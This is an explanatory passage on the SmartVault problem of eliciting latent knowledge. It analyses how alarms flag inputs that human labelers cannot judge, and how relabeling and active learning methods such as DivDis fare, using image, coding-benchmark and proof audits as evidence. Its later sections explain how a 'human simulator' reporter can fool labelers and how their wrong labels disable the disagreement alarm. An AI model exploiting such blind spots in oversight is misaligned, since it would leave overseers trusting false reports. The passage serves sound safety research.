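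An alarm based on distance from the training data would fire on an image that looks like nothing in a digit classifier's training set but plainly shows a handwritten digit, whereas a good disagreement alarm would not. Conversely, the ambiguous cat-or-dog images in Aitchison's model lie between two clusters of familiar images, so they may not be distant enough to set off a distance alarm. In a small experiment by Wang and Aitchison, a network trained only on clear cases made confident predictions everywhere, even far from the data, except in a narrow band around the boundary between classes. They had to add examples of outliers before its predictions also became uncertain far from the data.

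People can sometimes judge an input even when the training scheme has no correct label for it. Wang and Aitchison tested their detector by giving pictures of textures and house numbers to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Labelers who must call each of these pictures an animal or a vehicle can only guess, but they will agree at once if they may answer "none of these". So developers can make some flagged inputs judgeable by adding an answer to the form.

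### From "all" to a rate

Each premise is true of some inputs and false of others, so the conclusion can't be that people are unable to judge any flagged input. The weaker claim is that alarms show *adverse selection*, meaning that flagged inputs tend to be less judgeable than average. Let $u$ be the share of all inputs that are unjudgeable, $a$ the probability that the alarm fires on an unjudgeable input, and $b$ the probability that it fires on a judgeable one. By Bayes' rule,

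$$P(\text{unjudgeable}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{ua}{ua+(1-u)b}.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that people cannot judge 10% of inputs, and that the alarm fires on 30% of those and 3% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 3,000 that people cannot judge and 2,700 that they can. People therefore cannot judge 53% of the flagged inputs, compared with 10% of all inputs, but they could still label almost half of the flagged ones.

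The result depends on $u$ and on the ratio $a/b$, which is 10 here. With $u$ at 10%, if the alarm were only twice as likely to fire on unjudgeable inputs as on judgeable ones, 18% of flagged inputs would be unjudgeable. At a ratio of 1, the alarm would not select for unjudgeable inputs, and their share would stay at 10%. They become the majority only when the ratio exceeds 9. The claim that most flagged inputs are unjudgeable therefore requires either a very selective alarm or unjudgeable inputs that are already common.

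Selection also lowers the quality of the labels. Suppose the labelers are right 95% of the time on judgeable inputs and 50% of the time on the others. Across all inputs, their accuracy is

$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.5=90.5\%.$$

Label accuracy on flagged inputs is about 71%. A team that measured its labelers on a random sample would expect about one wrong label in ten, but would get almost three in ten on the inputs it used for repair. Inputs that people cannot judge would account for 92% of the wrong labels.

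Even 71% may be too optimistic. Labelers who guess on a yes-or-no question are right 50% of the time, but those who are confidently wrong do worse. If labelers were right on only 10% of the unjudgeable inputs, because most of those were convincing fakes, their accuracy on flagged inputs would drop to about 50%.

In this example, the alarm also misses 7,000 of the 10,000 inputs that people cannot judge. Even a perfect method for repairing flagged inputs would help with these only if the repairs generalized to them.

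### What repeated repair leaves behind

Operators will probably relabel more than once. Suppose that each round repairs 80% of the judgeable flagged inputs that remain and none of the unjudgeable ones. After $n$ rounds the unjudgeable share of the unrepaired inputs is

$$\frac{3000}{3000+2700\times0.2^{\,n}}.$$

| Rounds completed | Judgeable inputs left | Unjudgeable inputs left | Unjudgeable share | Accuracy of the next labels |
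|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,700 | 3,000 | 52.6% | 71% |
| 1 | 540 | 3,000 | 84.7% | 57% |
| 2 | 108 | 3,000 | 96.5% | 52% |
| 3 | 22 | 3,000 | 99.3% | 50% |

The unjudgeable inputs were there from the start, and their share rises because relabeling reduces the total number of unrepaired inputs from 5,700 to 3,022. The first round repairs 38% of the flagged inputs, the second repairs 12% of what is left, and the third repairs 3%, so a team that extrapolated from its first round would badly overestimate what relabeling can do. Labelers who go through the whole backlog again also give about 1,500 wrong answers on the unjudgeable inputs in every round, and training on these answers pushes the reporter toward the human simulator.

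The calculation assumes that no new inputs arrive, that labelers don't get better, and that repairing judgeable inputs doesn't affect the mapping elsewhere. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice. Suppose 2,700 new judgeable inputs set off the alarm before each round, for instance because the vault keeps moving to new buildings. The unjudgeable share then settles at about 47% instead of approaching 100%. If new unjudgeable inputs also arrive and nobody can clear them, they accumulate without limit and the share rises again.

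People can also learn to judge more inputs. If research or training made half of the remaining unjudgeable inputs judgeable after each round, the unjudgeable share would be 42% after one round and 39% after two. Researchers' work on the race signal in x-rays is a slow example of this. The repairs might also generalize, so that correcting a mapping on judgeable inputs corrects it on some that nobody can label. Wrong labels, however, can damage the mapping on inputs where it used to be right.

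A constant repair rate of 80% is also optimistic. The first round will tend to fix the easiest inputs, and retraining may then fix fewer of the judgeable inputs that remain, for the reasons Haller and his colleagues found. The unjudgeable share would then rise more slowly, but only because more judgeable inputs remained unrepaired.

### Does growing AI capability strengthen the selection?

More capable systems can propose plans that fewer people understand. If this raised the unjudgeable share of all inputs from 10% to 30% and nothing else changed, 81% of flagged inputs would be unjudgeable. The alarm wouldn't select for unjudgeable inputs any more strongly, because it would still be ten times as likely to fire on one of them as on an input people can judge.

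If the mapping improves on inputs people can judge and the alarm fires less often on them, a larger share of the flagged inputs will be ones people can't judge. If the alarm's rate on judgeable inputs fell from 3% to 1%, the unjudgeable share of flagged inputs would rise from 53% to 77%. Recht and his colleagues' results give this some support, because the more accurate classifiers in their study generally lost less accuracy on the new test images, most of which people could recognize. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.1 additional points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

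Haller et al.'s results suggest the opposite for language models. Larger Llama 3.1 models seemed, if anything, less robust to superficial changes in wording than smaller ones. If alarms fired on those failures, they would flag more inputs that people can judge. With alarms on 9% of judgeable inputs, the unjudgeable share of flagged inputs would drop to 27%. Neither study measured alarms and human judgment on the same inputs. Haller et al. compared sizes within a single model family, and the other study tested image classifiers from 2019 and earlier. It's plausible that capability strengthens the selection, but these experiments don't establish it.

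Better detectors have mixed effects too. Larger vision models help separate familiar from unfamiliar images, but Li and her colleagues found that even with the largest model they tested, any detector using its internal features would have an error of more than 5% on a hard comparison. An alarm that caught more of the unjudgeable inputs would raise $a$, making the flagged set look worse to the labelers, even though knowing about those inputs would make the operators safer.

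The capability of AI systems also affects what people can judge. If a system could show the labeler which of several hundred commands sends the diamond through the ceiling, the labeler could judge a scene they couldn't judge before, provided the explanation was right.

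## How often people can judge flagged inputs

The worked example assumed that the alarm is ten times as likely to fire on an input people can't judge as on one they can. Nobody seems to have measured the real ratio for a concept-mapping alarm. The nearest evidence comes from image classifiers, coding tests and mathematics problems, where researchers collected the inputs on which models were uncertain or failed, then examined how people judged them.

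### Eight classifiers and a crowd of raters

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested whether image classifiers are uncertain about the same pictures as people are. It used two datasets with many human votes per picture. In FER+, up to 10 raters chose one of eight expressions for each small grayscale photograph of a face. In CIFAR-10H, about 51 raters sorted each CIFAR-10 test image into one of ten classes. Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight classifiers on each dataset and compared each classifier's uncertainty with the spread of the human votes. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two measures put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.41 and 0.55 on FER+.

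Suppose an alarm fires whenever the eight classifiers disagree on a class. Singh and Pakrashi didn't build such an alarm, but the following percentages are calculated from their counts. A picture counts as "split" if its raters' votes were not unanimous.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures the alarm flags | 1,646 of 10,000 | 1,562 of 3,572 |
| Split pictures among the flagged ones | 84.5% | 88.1% |
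| Split pictures among the unflagged ones | 60.4% | 59.5% |
| Chance that the alarm flags a split picture | 21.6% | 53.5% |
| Chance that the alarm flags a unanimous picture | 7.2% | 18.6% |

The last two rows correspond to $a$ and $b$ in the formula for adverse selection, with "split" in place of "unjudgeable". Their ratio is about 3 on both datasets, so the alarm selects pictures that divide people, but much less strongly than in the invented example. With a ratio of 3, people would be unable to judge 25% of the flagged inputs in that example, instead of 53%.

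The alarm also misses most of the CIFAR-10H pictures that split people, since all eight classifiers agreed on 5,044 of those 6,435 pictures. Most of the classifiers chose the wrong class on only 8 of the 5,044, compared with 103 of the equivalent 1,195 on FER+. Singh and Pakrashi still treat confident agreement on a split picture as a failure, because in deployment nobody knows which confident answers are correct.

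### One dissenting vote out of 51

A single stray vote makes a picture "split", so the share of split pictures overstates how often people can't decide on a label. If each of 51 raters had a 2% chance of a slip on every picture, however clear, 64% of the pictures would be split, which is the share Singh and Pakrashi found. Real disagreement isn't spread so evenly, but most of the split pictures in CIFAR-10H show only slight disagreement. The count is also unreliable, since an earlier tally of votes on these images found that raters were unanimous on almost half of them, while Singh and Pakrashi's figure is 36%.

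People's answers can vary on many images even when few are really hard to judge. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 online annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, with about six people judging each image. Answers varied on 39.6% of the images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.973, and the majority answer differed from the original label on only about 3% of images. The study also included artificial digits that a neural network had blended from two real ones. Answers varied on 80.5% of these, and the majority contradicted the label supplied by a model on about a third, but alpha was still 0.835.

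A stricter test for the CIFAR-10 pictures is whether the most popular human answer matches the dataset's label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that it differs on 0.8% of the test images, or about 80 pictures. About 85% of the 1,646 flagged pictures split the raters, but even if the alarm had flagged all of the mismatches, the most popular answer would still match the label on about 95% of the flagged set. Most operators, though, will have something closer to a single labeler, who would do worse than 51 people voting.

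Faces are harder. Singh and Pakrashi also measured disagreement on a graded scale,

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i ,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $p_i$ is the share of raters who chose class $i$. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes spread evenly over all classes. Its average was 0.075 on CIFAR-10H and 0.247 on FER+. On pictures where the classifiers' average confidence was above 0.95, it was 0.057 and 0.156. From these figures one can work out the average for the remaining pictures, which are the ones an alarm for low confidence would flag. It comes to about 0.17 on CIFAR-10H and 0.33 on FER+.

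On CIFAR-10H, a score of 0.17 would result if about 7 of the 51 raters chose the same wrong animal or vehicle. On FER+, a score of 0.33 would result from an even split between two expressions. These scores are averages, and some flagged faces will be easy to judge while others will be impossible. But for a typical flagged face, a labeler can't expect a majority of her colleagues to agree with her.

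More raters might not resolve disagreement about flagged inputs. Disagreement on FER+ was greatest for contempt, disgust and fear, and Singh and Pakrashi attribute the dataset's ambiguity to the subjectivity of the task, since people from different cultures read emotions differently. The dataset does not record what the person in the photograph felt, so the majority vote has to serve as the correct label. If two raters mean different things by "contempt", the concept has no agreed boundary, and more labels will not settle the case that a low-confidence alarm has flagged.

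### Agreement in the places where a classifier fails

In an older experiment, people judged pictures that a classifier got wrong. Such pictures are closer to what an ideal alarm would flag than pictures the classifier was merely uncertain about. In *Defuse*, Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021) used a generative network to produce slight variations on training images. They kept the variations that a classifier appeared to misclassify and grouped similar ones together. One group might contain thin sixes that the classifier labeled as ones, for example. Five paid workers then labeled each of ten samples from every group. A group counted as a failure region if more than half of the workers' labels for its samples contradicted the classifier's.

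The researchers measured the share of workers who gave the most popular label. For handwritten digits, it averaged 79% inside the failure regions and 87% in the other groups. For photographs of house numbers, it was 67% inside and 83% outside. Both gaps are in the direction adverse selection predicts, but the standard errors are as large as 8 percentage points, so chance may explain part of the gaps. The researchers also discarded answers of "none of the above", which may make workers appear to agree more than they did.

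With five workers, 67% agreement is only slightly more than a three-to-two majority. A team that asked one person to label each flagged house number would often get a label that a second person would disagree with.

Slack and his co-authors also tried German traffic signs, which come in 43 types. They doubted that the workers knew the signs well enough, so they labeled the groups themselves. This is a mild case of missing expertise, because anyone who had learned the signs could judge them, and the researchers were already available to do so.

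Retraining on the new labels raised accuracy in the failure regions from about 30% to 96% on the digits, 99.9% on the house numbers and 86% on the signs. However, the researchers scored the retrained classifiers against labels from the same annotators. If the annotators had misread a whole group of house numbers, the classifier would have learned the mistake and its wrong answers would have been counted as correct.

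### Contradicting the recorded answer

Another way to raise an alarm is to compare a model's answer with a label people gave earlier. When a good model persistently contradicts the label, either the input is hard or the label is wrong. Image researchers have long known that the label is often wrong. Guo cites a 2022 estimate by Vasudevan and colleagues that about half of the best ImageNet models' remaining mistakes were not actually mistakes.

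Guo's own measurement is much larger. It uses new labels from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), for which seven trained annotators drew boxes around the noticeable objects in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the same images, and all 66 contradicted the original label on 1,892 of them. The annotators had marked 59 of these (3.1%) as unsure, compared with about 2% of all the images.

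Annotators reached a decision on 1,833 of the images. The original label was wrong for 61% of these, compared with 11.1% overall. Another 26% were correctly labeled but also contained other objects that have ImageNet classes. Only 11% were hard images in the usual sense: correctly labeled pictures of a single kind of object that no classifier could identify.

Pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong were only slightly more likely than others to leave the annotators unsure. This counts against the claim that alarms select inputs people can't judge. The flags mostly picked out earlier human errors, which people could correct when they looked again.

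But annotators can also be wrong about images they didn't mark as unsure. Another team had relabeled the same 50,000 images a few years earlier by asking raters to accept or reject classes that models had proposed. The two sets of labels agree on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. On the rest, at least one team made a mistake or used the class name differently. By the older labels, 69% of the flagged images had been mislabeled, compared with 61% by the newer ones. So the share that people can't reliably judge is at least the 3.1% that the annotators marked as unsure, and it may be much higher.

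Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the guidelines before applying them, but new questions kept forcing them to revise. They settled whether a toy gun counts as a gun by adding a tag for toys, drawings and other imitations, which is how one deals with an open concept. A photograph labeled as a Saharan horned viper posed a different problem. It actually showed a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to anyone but an expert. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, so the answer came from a record outside the image.

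Volkov and colleagues also describe a smaller test on a set of challenging images where answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, contradicted the annotators' labels. In about half of these cases, the annotators admitted a mistake or added the model's answer to their own. In the other half, they kept their label, and the team judges that they were right to. The annotators' second judgments were evidently better than their first, though the team acknowledges that seeing a model's prediction may nudge people toward it.

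### Faulty tests and faulty theorems

Software engineers have reviewed flagged inputs that take far longer to judge than a photograph. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each built from a real issue in an open-source project. A model receives the issue's description and must change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

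They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In one case, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one bug but the tests check for three.

So for most of the flagged problems, people could tell that the recorded standard of correctness was wrong. Three experts had independently reviewed each of the 500 problems for such faults when OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, and had judged these sound. The 2026 reviewers had more people on each problem and a much shorter list than the first group, which had to get through 1,699 candidates. They also knew that a strong model kept failing on these problems. An alarm can therefore make an input easier to judge simply because people know to examine it closely.

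OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the cases where the agents had named a type of fault. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task.

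The online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* mentions an independent audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's two reviews had found 27% and 34% of tasks to be broken. Much of the difference may come from OpenAI's broader definition, which includes solvable tasks whose tests are too weak to catch a bad solution. Without the tasks where this was the main fault, OpenAI's figures fall to about 23% and 25%.

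The hardest material comes from FrontierMath, a collection of original problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. By May 11, 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page of Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them. A month later, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page.

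Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so the reviewers reached an answer they were willing to publish for 92% of the faulty problems. Epoch AI removed 5 of the 128 faulty problems in the three easier tiers, but 7 of the 19 in the hardest tier. It doesn't give its reasons, and 19 is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if people find it harder to correct answers as problems approach the limit of their ability.

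### Inputs that nobody has labeled before

All of these flagged inputs came from collections in which each input already had an answer. If curators drop what they can't label, as the argument for selection assumes, the least judgeable inputs were removed before any model was tested on them. These studies therefore probably overstate how often people could judge flagged inputs in deployment. Also, many of the flags marked disagreements with an existing answer, which a new plan for the SmartVault would not have.

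The raters in the image studies also had the advantage of seeing the same picture as the classifier, whereas the vault's predictor may represent a theft that the camera doesn't show the labeler. Relabeling most needs to work for alarms on concept mappings in systems that have more information about the input than the people labeling it. None of these experiments tested either such an alarm or such a system.

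Mathematicians' recent experience with AI-written proofs gives some idea of what judging such a system's output is like. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University is a member of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians evaluate these proofs. He says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the team learned in its first round how difficult checking the results can be. Models may cite a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or make the crucial mistake in the middle of a tedious calculation, where a reader is likely to miss it.

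Longer proofs are harder for people to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous open question about the mathematics behind particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that five physicists are deciding what to do with it and want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. They are among the best available labelers, and they have not yet reached an answer.

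Even with a formal check, people still have to judge whether it checks the right argument. OpenAI had published an earlier proof, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each logical step. About four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, but because its argument is different, the code running without errors doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct.

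These anecdotes involve unusually hard material and don't show how often people can judge flagged inputs. Researchers could measure this using the language models that Johnston and his co-authors trained to answer differently for Alice and Bob, which already have alarms and questions with known answers. They would still need to give flagged and unflagged questions to people who have too little time or knowledge to work them all out, and compare how often those people are right on each set.

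## Relabeling flagged inputs and retraining on the answers

Even when people can judge a flagged input, operators still have to turn their answer into a repair. The standard procedure is *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. It begins with a mapping fitted to a small labeled set and a large pool of unlabeled inputs, and then repeats five steps:

1. Score each input in the pool, usually by how uncertain the mapping is about it.
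2. Choose a batch of inputs with high scores.
3. Collect labels for the batch.
4. Add the labels to the training set and fit the mapping again.
5. Recheck the remaining inputs with the new mapping.

In the SmartVault, the alarm would provide the scores in step 1, and in step 5 the operators would check whether it still fires. Unlike most users of active learning, they can't skip an input that is hard to label and pick another, because they have to decide about the plan that set off the alarm.

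### Ten labels instead of two thousand

Labeling the most uncertain inputs first can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose that only the diamond's distance from the center of the vault matters, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the concept "inside" stops applying at some unknown distance $\theta$. The algorithm first selects a diamond at 0.5 for labeling. If the labeler answers "outside", $\theta$ must be smaller, so the algorithm next selects a diamond at 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining range, and ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale. With randomly chosen distances, it would take about 2,000 labels to make the average remaining range that small.

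This calculation assumes that the labeler is always right. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.3 and she wrongly answers "inside" to the first question. The search moves to the range from 0.5 to 1, and nine correct answers then narrow it to 0.5. The resulting mapping agrees with all ten labels but is wrong about every diamond between 0.3 and 0.5. The search saves labels by skipping questions whose answers it can already infer, so it collects no extra answers that could expose the mistake.

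### One answer that decides between two concepts

Active learning works best when the training data fit several concepts that people can easily tell apart. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* gives an example. It comes from Aligned AI, a company where Stuart Armstrong works on *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations that its training examples didn't cover. In the benchmark's labeled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it, and every face that isn't smiling has "SAD". A classifier could label all of these images correctly by recognizing the expression or by reading the word.

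The algorithm also receives unlabeled images, some showing a smiling face captioned "SAD" or an unsmiling face captioned "HAPPY". It must produce two classifiers, one for each reading of the labels. It can then show a person an unsmiling face captioned "HAPPY" and ask for the right label. If the person answers "sad", the developers wanted an expression classifier, and if the answer is "happy", they wanted a text reader. Aligned AI points out that this answer provides information about the algorithm's whole goal, whereas ordinary relabeling might correct only one image. This is close to what a repair requires, because one label can correct the mapping on every image where face and caption conflict.

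The same problem occurs in medical images. Many x-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier trained on them may learn to detect the drain, and so do worse on patients who haven't been treated yet. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this case to motivate their method, DivDis. They explain it with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, where a classifier might be recognizing either the animal or the background. One labeled photograph of a cow in a desert would be enough to determine which.

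DivDis trains one network with several output layers, or *heads*, each of which is a separate classifier $f_i$. It minimizes

$$\sum_i L_{\text{label}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i L_{\text{balance}}(f_i).$$

The first term makes every head fit the labeled data. In the second, $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled data, which is zero when one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. DivDis penalizes mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement because a head that always contradicted another would still be using the same feature. The last term stops a head from giving nearly all the unlabeled images the same label, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two penalties. After training, DivDis ranks the unlabeled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, requests labels for the top few, and keeps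 the head that gets the most of them right.

Lee and his co-authors tested DivDis on photographs of birds, using a labeled set in which every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. On the worst combination of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy. Two independently trained networks reached 36.0%, even when the researchers used queried labels to choose between them, presumably because both had learned mostly from the background. On the birds and on a set of celebrity portraits, DivDis with 4 labels from the new distribution did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128 labels.

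DivDis isn't reliable everywhere. In the standard version of the portrait task, it reached only 55.0% on the worst group, while a rival method tuned with group labels reached 81.1%. According to Aligned AI, DivDis also tends to work best when face and caption conflict in about half of the unlabeled images. Expression and caption are then independent, as the training objective assumes. If only 10% conflict, perfect classifiers for expression and caption would agree on 90% of the images, and the objective would penalize them for it. Aligned AI reports that its own method scored 0.925 at the 10% rate, on a scale where mostly random behavior can reach 0.75. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* also found that methods of this family are highly sensitive to the data distribution. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong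 and colleagues (2025) proposed learning a set of concepts for cases where a misleading feature predicts the training labels perfectly.

People also need to be able to see which concepts are competing. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, recreates an old story about a tank detector that had actually learned to tell bright photographs from dark ones. Their algorithm found a second classifier that fitted the training labels, and the two images on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough for a person to see which one detected tanks. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a case with hundreds of possible classifiers. Each training image shows two stacked digits, either both zeros or both ones. People see a top digit and a bottom digit, but each curve of each zero would also work as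 a feature. The unlabeled images determine which distinctions matter. If a zero sometimes appears above a one, the classifier has to depend on either the top digit or the bottom one.

Choosing among many rival classifiers may take only a few labels. In principle, eight well-chosen yes-or-no answers could identify one classifier out of 256. But each question requires an input that a person can judge, and rival interpretations of a predictor's internal state may not differ in any way visible in a picture.

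A person can sometimes choose between heads without labeling any new input. In another experiment, Lee and his co-authors pasted a digit beside a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half predicted the label. A heat map of one training image showed that one head depended on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew the label was meant to describe the vehicle could pick the right head from that map. A comparable tool for the SmartVault would show whether a reporter depends on the diamond's location or on how the scene looks to an observer. Operators could then reject the human simulator without judging any faked videos, but they would need a far better view of the network's computation than a heat map gives.

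### Correct labels that the model can't use

Active learning can fail even when the labels are right. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing training examples for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, none consistently did better than choosing at random, and some did worse.

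To find out why, they trained a model on the whole labeled pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer after each pass through the data. In VQA-2, the standard dataset for this task, confidence stayed low for 25% to 30% of the examples. Most of the selection methods look for low confidence or for disagreement between predictions, so they picked a large proportion of these examples early on. After retraining, the model was still unsure about similar examples, and the methods picked more of them.

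Some of the hard examples in VQA-2 required the model to read text in the picture, as in "What is the first word on the black car?", and the others required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol stands for. In GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions, some hard examples had several correct answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when several things are on it, and the others needed several steps of reasoning. Karamcheti and his co-authors sampled 100 hard examples, and all fell into these four groups. When they removed half of the pool, mostly such examples, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less.

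People could have judged many of these inputs easily, since reading a word on a car takes no special skill. The labels all came from existing datasets, so no one had to label anything during the experiment. The models still failed to learn from those labels. A similar failure could occur in the vault. If the predictor's internal state contains nothing about the serial number engraved on the diamond, no amount of correct labeling will produce a reporter that can distinguish the original from an otherwise identical stone with a different number. The alarm may keep firing on such scenes, and the operators may keep paying for labels.

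In *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023) found much the same with text. Their model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It started with 500 labeled examples from a mixed pool of 60,000 and received 500 more in each of seven rounds. No selection method consistently did better than random choice. The methods based on uncertainty picked more and more examples that the model couldn't learn.

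Some of these examples were hard because their labels were wrong. In one, the first sentence described a man sitting in a canoe beside a lake, and the second said a man was sitting outside. The pair was labeled as if the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, but the model reasonably predicted, with high confidence, that it followed. Many of the least learnable examples from two of the three sources had label errors or no clear answer, while those from the third seemed to require more advanced reasoning, such as working out someone's age from a date of birth.

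Snijders and his co-authors then removed the quarter of the pool that ranked worst for learnability and ran the selection again. On a separate test set, choosing the most uncertain examples now scored 77.8%, up from 75.6% before the removal, while choosing at random scored 74.2%, down from 74.4%. Results varied by about two points between runs, so the improvement is only suggestive.

A model trained only on hard and unlearnable examples got 34% accuracy on the easiest source, no better than guessing among three options, whereas one trained on easy and medium examples got 86%. But on the most difficult source, training on medium and hard examples worked slightly better than training on easy and medium ones.

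Operators can't copy the removal step directly, because both teams needed labels for the whole pool to find out which examples the model couldn't learn. But they can run a smaller test by labeling part of a group of similar flagged inputs and retraining. Accuracy on the rest of the group should then rise. If it doesn't, more labels of the same kind probably won't repair the mapping, and the problem may lie in the model or the labels.

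### What "I can't tell" is worth

Labelers of flagged inputs will sometimes be wrong or have no answer. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, analyze the search for a threshold $\theta$ when the labeler may abstain. They assume that moving an input closer to the threshold never makes her less likely to abstain, and that when she does answer, she is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

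Their algorithm repeatedly asks the labeler about three points that divide the remaining range into quarters. If her labels at the first point clearly show which side of the threshold it is on, the algorithm may be able to discard a quarter of the range. It can also discard the first quarter without relying on any of her labels if she abstains clearly more often at the middle point than at the first, because the threshold must then be closer to the middle point.

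This works only if the abstention rate changes with distance from the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is at 0.3 and the labeler abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Her abstentions don't help locate the threshold within that range, so the algorithm has to rely on her error-prone labels. In the vault, a labeler might abstain mainly because the lights are off. Her abstentions would then show which scenes are dark, and an algorithm that assumed they were near the concept's boundary would search in the wrong place.

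The analysis also shows that the algorithm needs many more questions if she has to guess when she doesn't know the answer. Suppose that at distance $\Delta$ from the threshold she knows the answer with probability $q=\Delta^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly her knowledge fades near the threshold. If she abstains whenever she doesn't know, every answer she gives is correct. If she flips a coin instead, she is right with probability $(1+q)/2$. To find the threshold to within $\epsilon$, the algorithm needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-\gamma}$ questions if she abstains and $\epsilon^{-2\gamma}$ if she guesses, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, that is 100 questions versus 10,000, before constants.

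A single input shows why. If $q$ is 10%, asking 29 independent labelers who may abstain gives a 95% chance of at least one answer, which will be correct. If labelers must guess, each is right 55% of the time, and about 270 are needed for the majority to have a 95% chance of being right. Yan and colleagues write that a noisy label might mislead the algorithm but an abstention never does. This holds under their assumptions, which exclude the labeler in the dark vault.

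In the earlier invented example, people could judge 2,700 of the 5,700 flagged inputs, and the first round of relabeling produced 1,635 wrong labels. If the labelers had answered "I can't tell" on the other 3,000, the training set would have gained 2,700 labels, 135 of them wrong. The reporter's answers on the other 3,000 inputs would remain uncorrected, but those inputs would not push it toward the human simulator.

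A team can also learn from which inputs each labeler abstains on. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) considers labelers with unknown abstention rates, including crowd workers who each know only part of the subject. *Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2017) concludes that an algorithm should learn from labelers' abstention patterns. If one operator always abstains on scenes with laser sensors and another never does, the team should send laser scenes to the second, provided her answers on them are right.

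None of this catches confident errors. Someone looking at a perfect replica sees no reason to abstain. If most labelers are wrong about an input, the assumption that answers are right at least half the time fails, and a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely.

### How wrong labels silence the alarm

Labelers can make many careless mistakes and still identify the better of two classifiers. If each label has a 71% chance of being right, as in the first round of the invented example, and the mistakes are independent, 15 labels will favor the better classifier 96% of the time.

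This doesn't work in the SmartVault, because the labeler's mistakes there aren't independent. Suppose DivDis worked perfectly and produced two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator. It would then select scenes where their answers differ for the labeler to label. But if she has only the video and the actions to go by, her labels agree with the human simulator on all of them. After 16 labels, the human simulator has matched every one and the direct translator none, and more labels would only confirm the wrong choice. A labeler with an extra camera could reverse that choice, but a reporter that simulates a person with that camera would then fit her labels as well as the direct translator does.

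The choice would also disable any alarm based on disagreement between the two reporters, because discarding the direct translator leaves only one reporter's answers. In step 5 of the loop, the operators would see no flags, and the remaining reporter would match all their labels, but it would still answer "yes" when a thief had left a replica.

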